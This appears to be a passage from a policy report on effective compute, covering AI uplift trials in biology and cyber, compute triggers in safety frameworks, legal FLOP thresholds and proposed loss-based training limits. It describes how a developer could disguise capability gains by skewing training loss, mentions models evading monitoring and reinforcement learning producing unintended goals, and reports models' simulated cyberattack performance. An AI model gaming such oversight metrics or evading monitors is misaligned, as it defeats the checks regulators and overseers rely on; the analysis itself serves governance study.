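A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 gives some of the best evidence on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports how 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half could use language models and the rest had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group, although the models did well on written biology tests. The pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with either no benefit or a large one, and the best models are now much stronger than those in the trial.

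Cyber tests are closer to the real activity, but usually easier. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Kimi K3 completed one such attack, but TechInformed notes that this is little evidence of how reliably it could attack a real company.

Real-world figures are also hard to interpret. After Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious software weaknesses reported by 21 of them was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the programme came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much spending. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The model was clearly better than earlier ones at turning a known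 weakness into a working attack, but that is only part of what an attacker needs.

Models are approaching the upper limits of tests of AI research ability. In 2024, they could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached its maximum score. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the longest that METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speed-up requires evidence from inside the companies. An index built on public data can't measure it either.

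### Effective compute in safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute quadruples in about six months and doubles in about three.

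For a safety margin, Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Since tests came after every fourfold increase in effective compute, this left a spare factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If the measurement understated growth in effective compute by more than that, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and no floor on the loss, an error of only 2% in the loss is enough to understate growth by a factor of about 1.5.

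The trigger also depends on how a company measures effective compute. Anthropic's first policy suggested tracking loss, and by that measure effective compute barely rose between GPT-4o and o3. A fourfold trigger would have missed the jump in capability, so the three-month rule mattered.

Later versions rely less on a multiple of compute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the factor of four but defined it through automated tests in risky domains, and required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques. Version 3.0, from February 2026, centers on risk reports due every three to six months. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the doubling rule and adopted a framework that covers every new frontier model it plans to release, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

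These changes make sense because effective compute is hard to measure. A company that releases a model every few months can test each one without calculating its effective compute. The multiple is still useful during a long training run, or for models that a company uses internally for months before release, because a rule based on release dates would miss both.

### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Lawmakers set their thresholds in raw training compute rather than effective compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 1e26 operations, including later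 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model above the threshold, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute thresholds to regulate AI. They argue that compute is easy to measure and difficult to cheat on, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it to some extent. It also tracks the cost of a model, so a high threshold spares small companies. They think regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

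Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. Falcon took about five times as much training compute, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the distribution of models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

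Hooker and the defenders of thresholds disagree less than it seems, because both want compute used alongside other evidence. In practice, what matters is how many dangerous models a first filter would miss, and events in 2026 support Hooker. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that most of that year's Claude models fall below SB 53's threshold, even with post-training included. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he thinks its training is more efficient.

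In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had raised the related concern that lawmakers in several countries assumed more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning and other methods. That concern has held up much better than Caputo's view that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's recent loss figures contradict.

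Replacing raw FLOP with effective compute would account for developers who use compute more efficiently, but regulators would find the measure much harder to apply. They would need each company's scaling curves to calculate it, and two experts could reasonably get answers that differ severalfold. A company could dispute the result in court. Disputes over raw FLOP, by contrast, are mostly about what to count.

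A regulator also has to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to keep covering models as capable as the first ones that crossed it, a threshold of 1e25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7e23 after three years, assuming efficiency improves 3× a year. A threshold meant to cover only the largest runs would instead have to rise to about 1.25e27 over the same period if those runs keep growing 5× a year. A fixed threshold gradually covers more models, but also misses more of those that are as capable as the first ones it covered. A regulator can use an index of effective compute to decide how fast to lower the threshold in the first case, but the index is irrelevant in the second.

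### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss to decide when developers should stop as well as when they should test. Companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

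Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold automatically accounts for better pretraining methods. One METR researcher, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss directionally much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But loss per token isn't comparable between models that use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 190. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 275, their losses are 0.76 and 0.69, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character instead would fix this.

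Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warns that a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

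A subtler version, in which a model gives a probability of 1e-30 to one token in every thousand, would add 0.069 to its average loss. At the rate METR measured for OpenAI since February 2026, that would be enough to hide more than five months of progress. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain models to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might switch to a different training objective for good reasons and end up with a worse loss on the agreed test.

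Kaplan's other main objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track pretraining loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

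Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about effort moving elsewhere. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. Meanwhile, better pretraining methods would accumulate unused. Someone could steal them, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly.

They still support the proposal. They think the reserve of unused methods does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that an imperfect standard would be a basis for a better one. The benefit depends heavily on what companies do with the freed compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would rather limit the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, and have auditors check it. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence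 explosion by a year. This approach covers both pretraining and post-training, and does not require measuring capability.

### How old hazards reach smaller developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better methods. A given level of capability takes less compute each year, so more people can afford to reach it. Developers with the most compute can use the same improvements to reach new levels. Large developers will therefore usually find a dangerous capability first, and smaller ones will reach it later. Pilz and colleagues want governments and large developers to use that interval to identify the danger and prepare for it.

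The catch-up gain determines how long the interval lasts. Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous level of capability with its full training budget, and a smaller group's compute budget stays constant. The table shows how long it takes before the group can train an equally capable model, assuming it learns new methods as soon as they exist.

| Smaller group's compute | Catch-up gain of 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
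|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

A run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, at 4e14 operations a second each. If the compute required fell a hundredfold, 320 chips would be enough. Some plans for an international agreement assume that governments can monitor every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Based on Anthropic's figures, backslashN worries that this assumption will fail sooner if the best models already take less compute than the planners thought. One reply is that McCandlish's claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

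Open models give a direct measure of the delay. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on the general index, according to Epoch AI. In cyber, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. At a catch-up gain of 10× a year, we would expect a lag of 4 to 7 months from developers with a quarter to half of the leaders' compute. Developers who distil the leaders' models could keep up using much less compute.

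The average hides large differences between skills, however. Kimi K3 finished no tasks in the exploit test that the leaders passed about half the time. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that it produced no verified solutions on the hardest set of tasks but was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks. AISI warns that its measured lag does not show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump.

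Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, others can use it without training their own. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Running costs then matter more than training compute. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completes less of the attack.

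### When to test and what is dangerous

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Their safety frameworks usually set out separately how and when they will test for those capabilities.

An index of effective compute is suited to deciding when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The trigger should be sensitive, even if that produces many false alarms, because a missed test could lead to serious harm, while an unnecessary one takes some staff time and compute. A sensible rule would also include backups, requiring tests after a doubling of effective compute, after three months, or after an unexpected rise in a capability index, whichever comes first. The last two conditions would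 trigger tests of a model like o3, whose gains hardly appear in loss.

Deciding whether a model is dangerous requires hazard tests and evidence about safeguards and defenders. A general index might well have prompted tests of both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but only the biology trial gave Anthropic a reason to treat them differently. A law banning every model above some level of effective compute would ban some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

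The index becomes useful again after a test finds a dangerous capability in a model. The level of effective compute that warrants concern can then be based on that model's known training run instead of a guess. The catch-up gain gives a rough date by which others could reproduce the capability, which defenders can use for planning. They should plan for the early end of the range, since a stolen or published model would give others the capability immediately.
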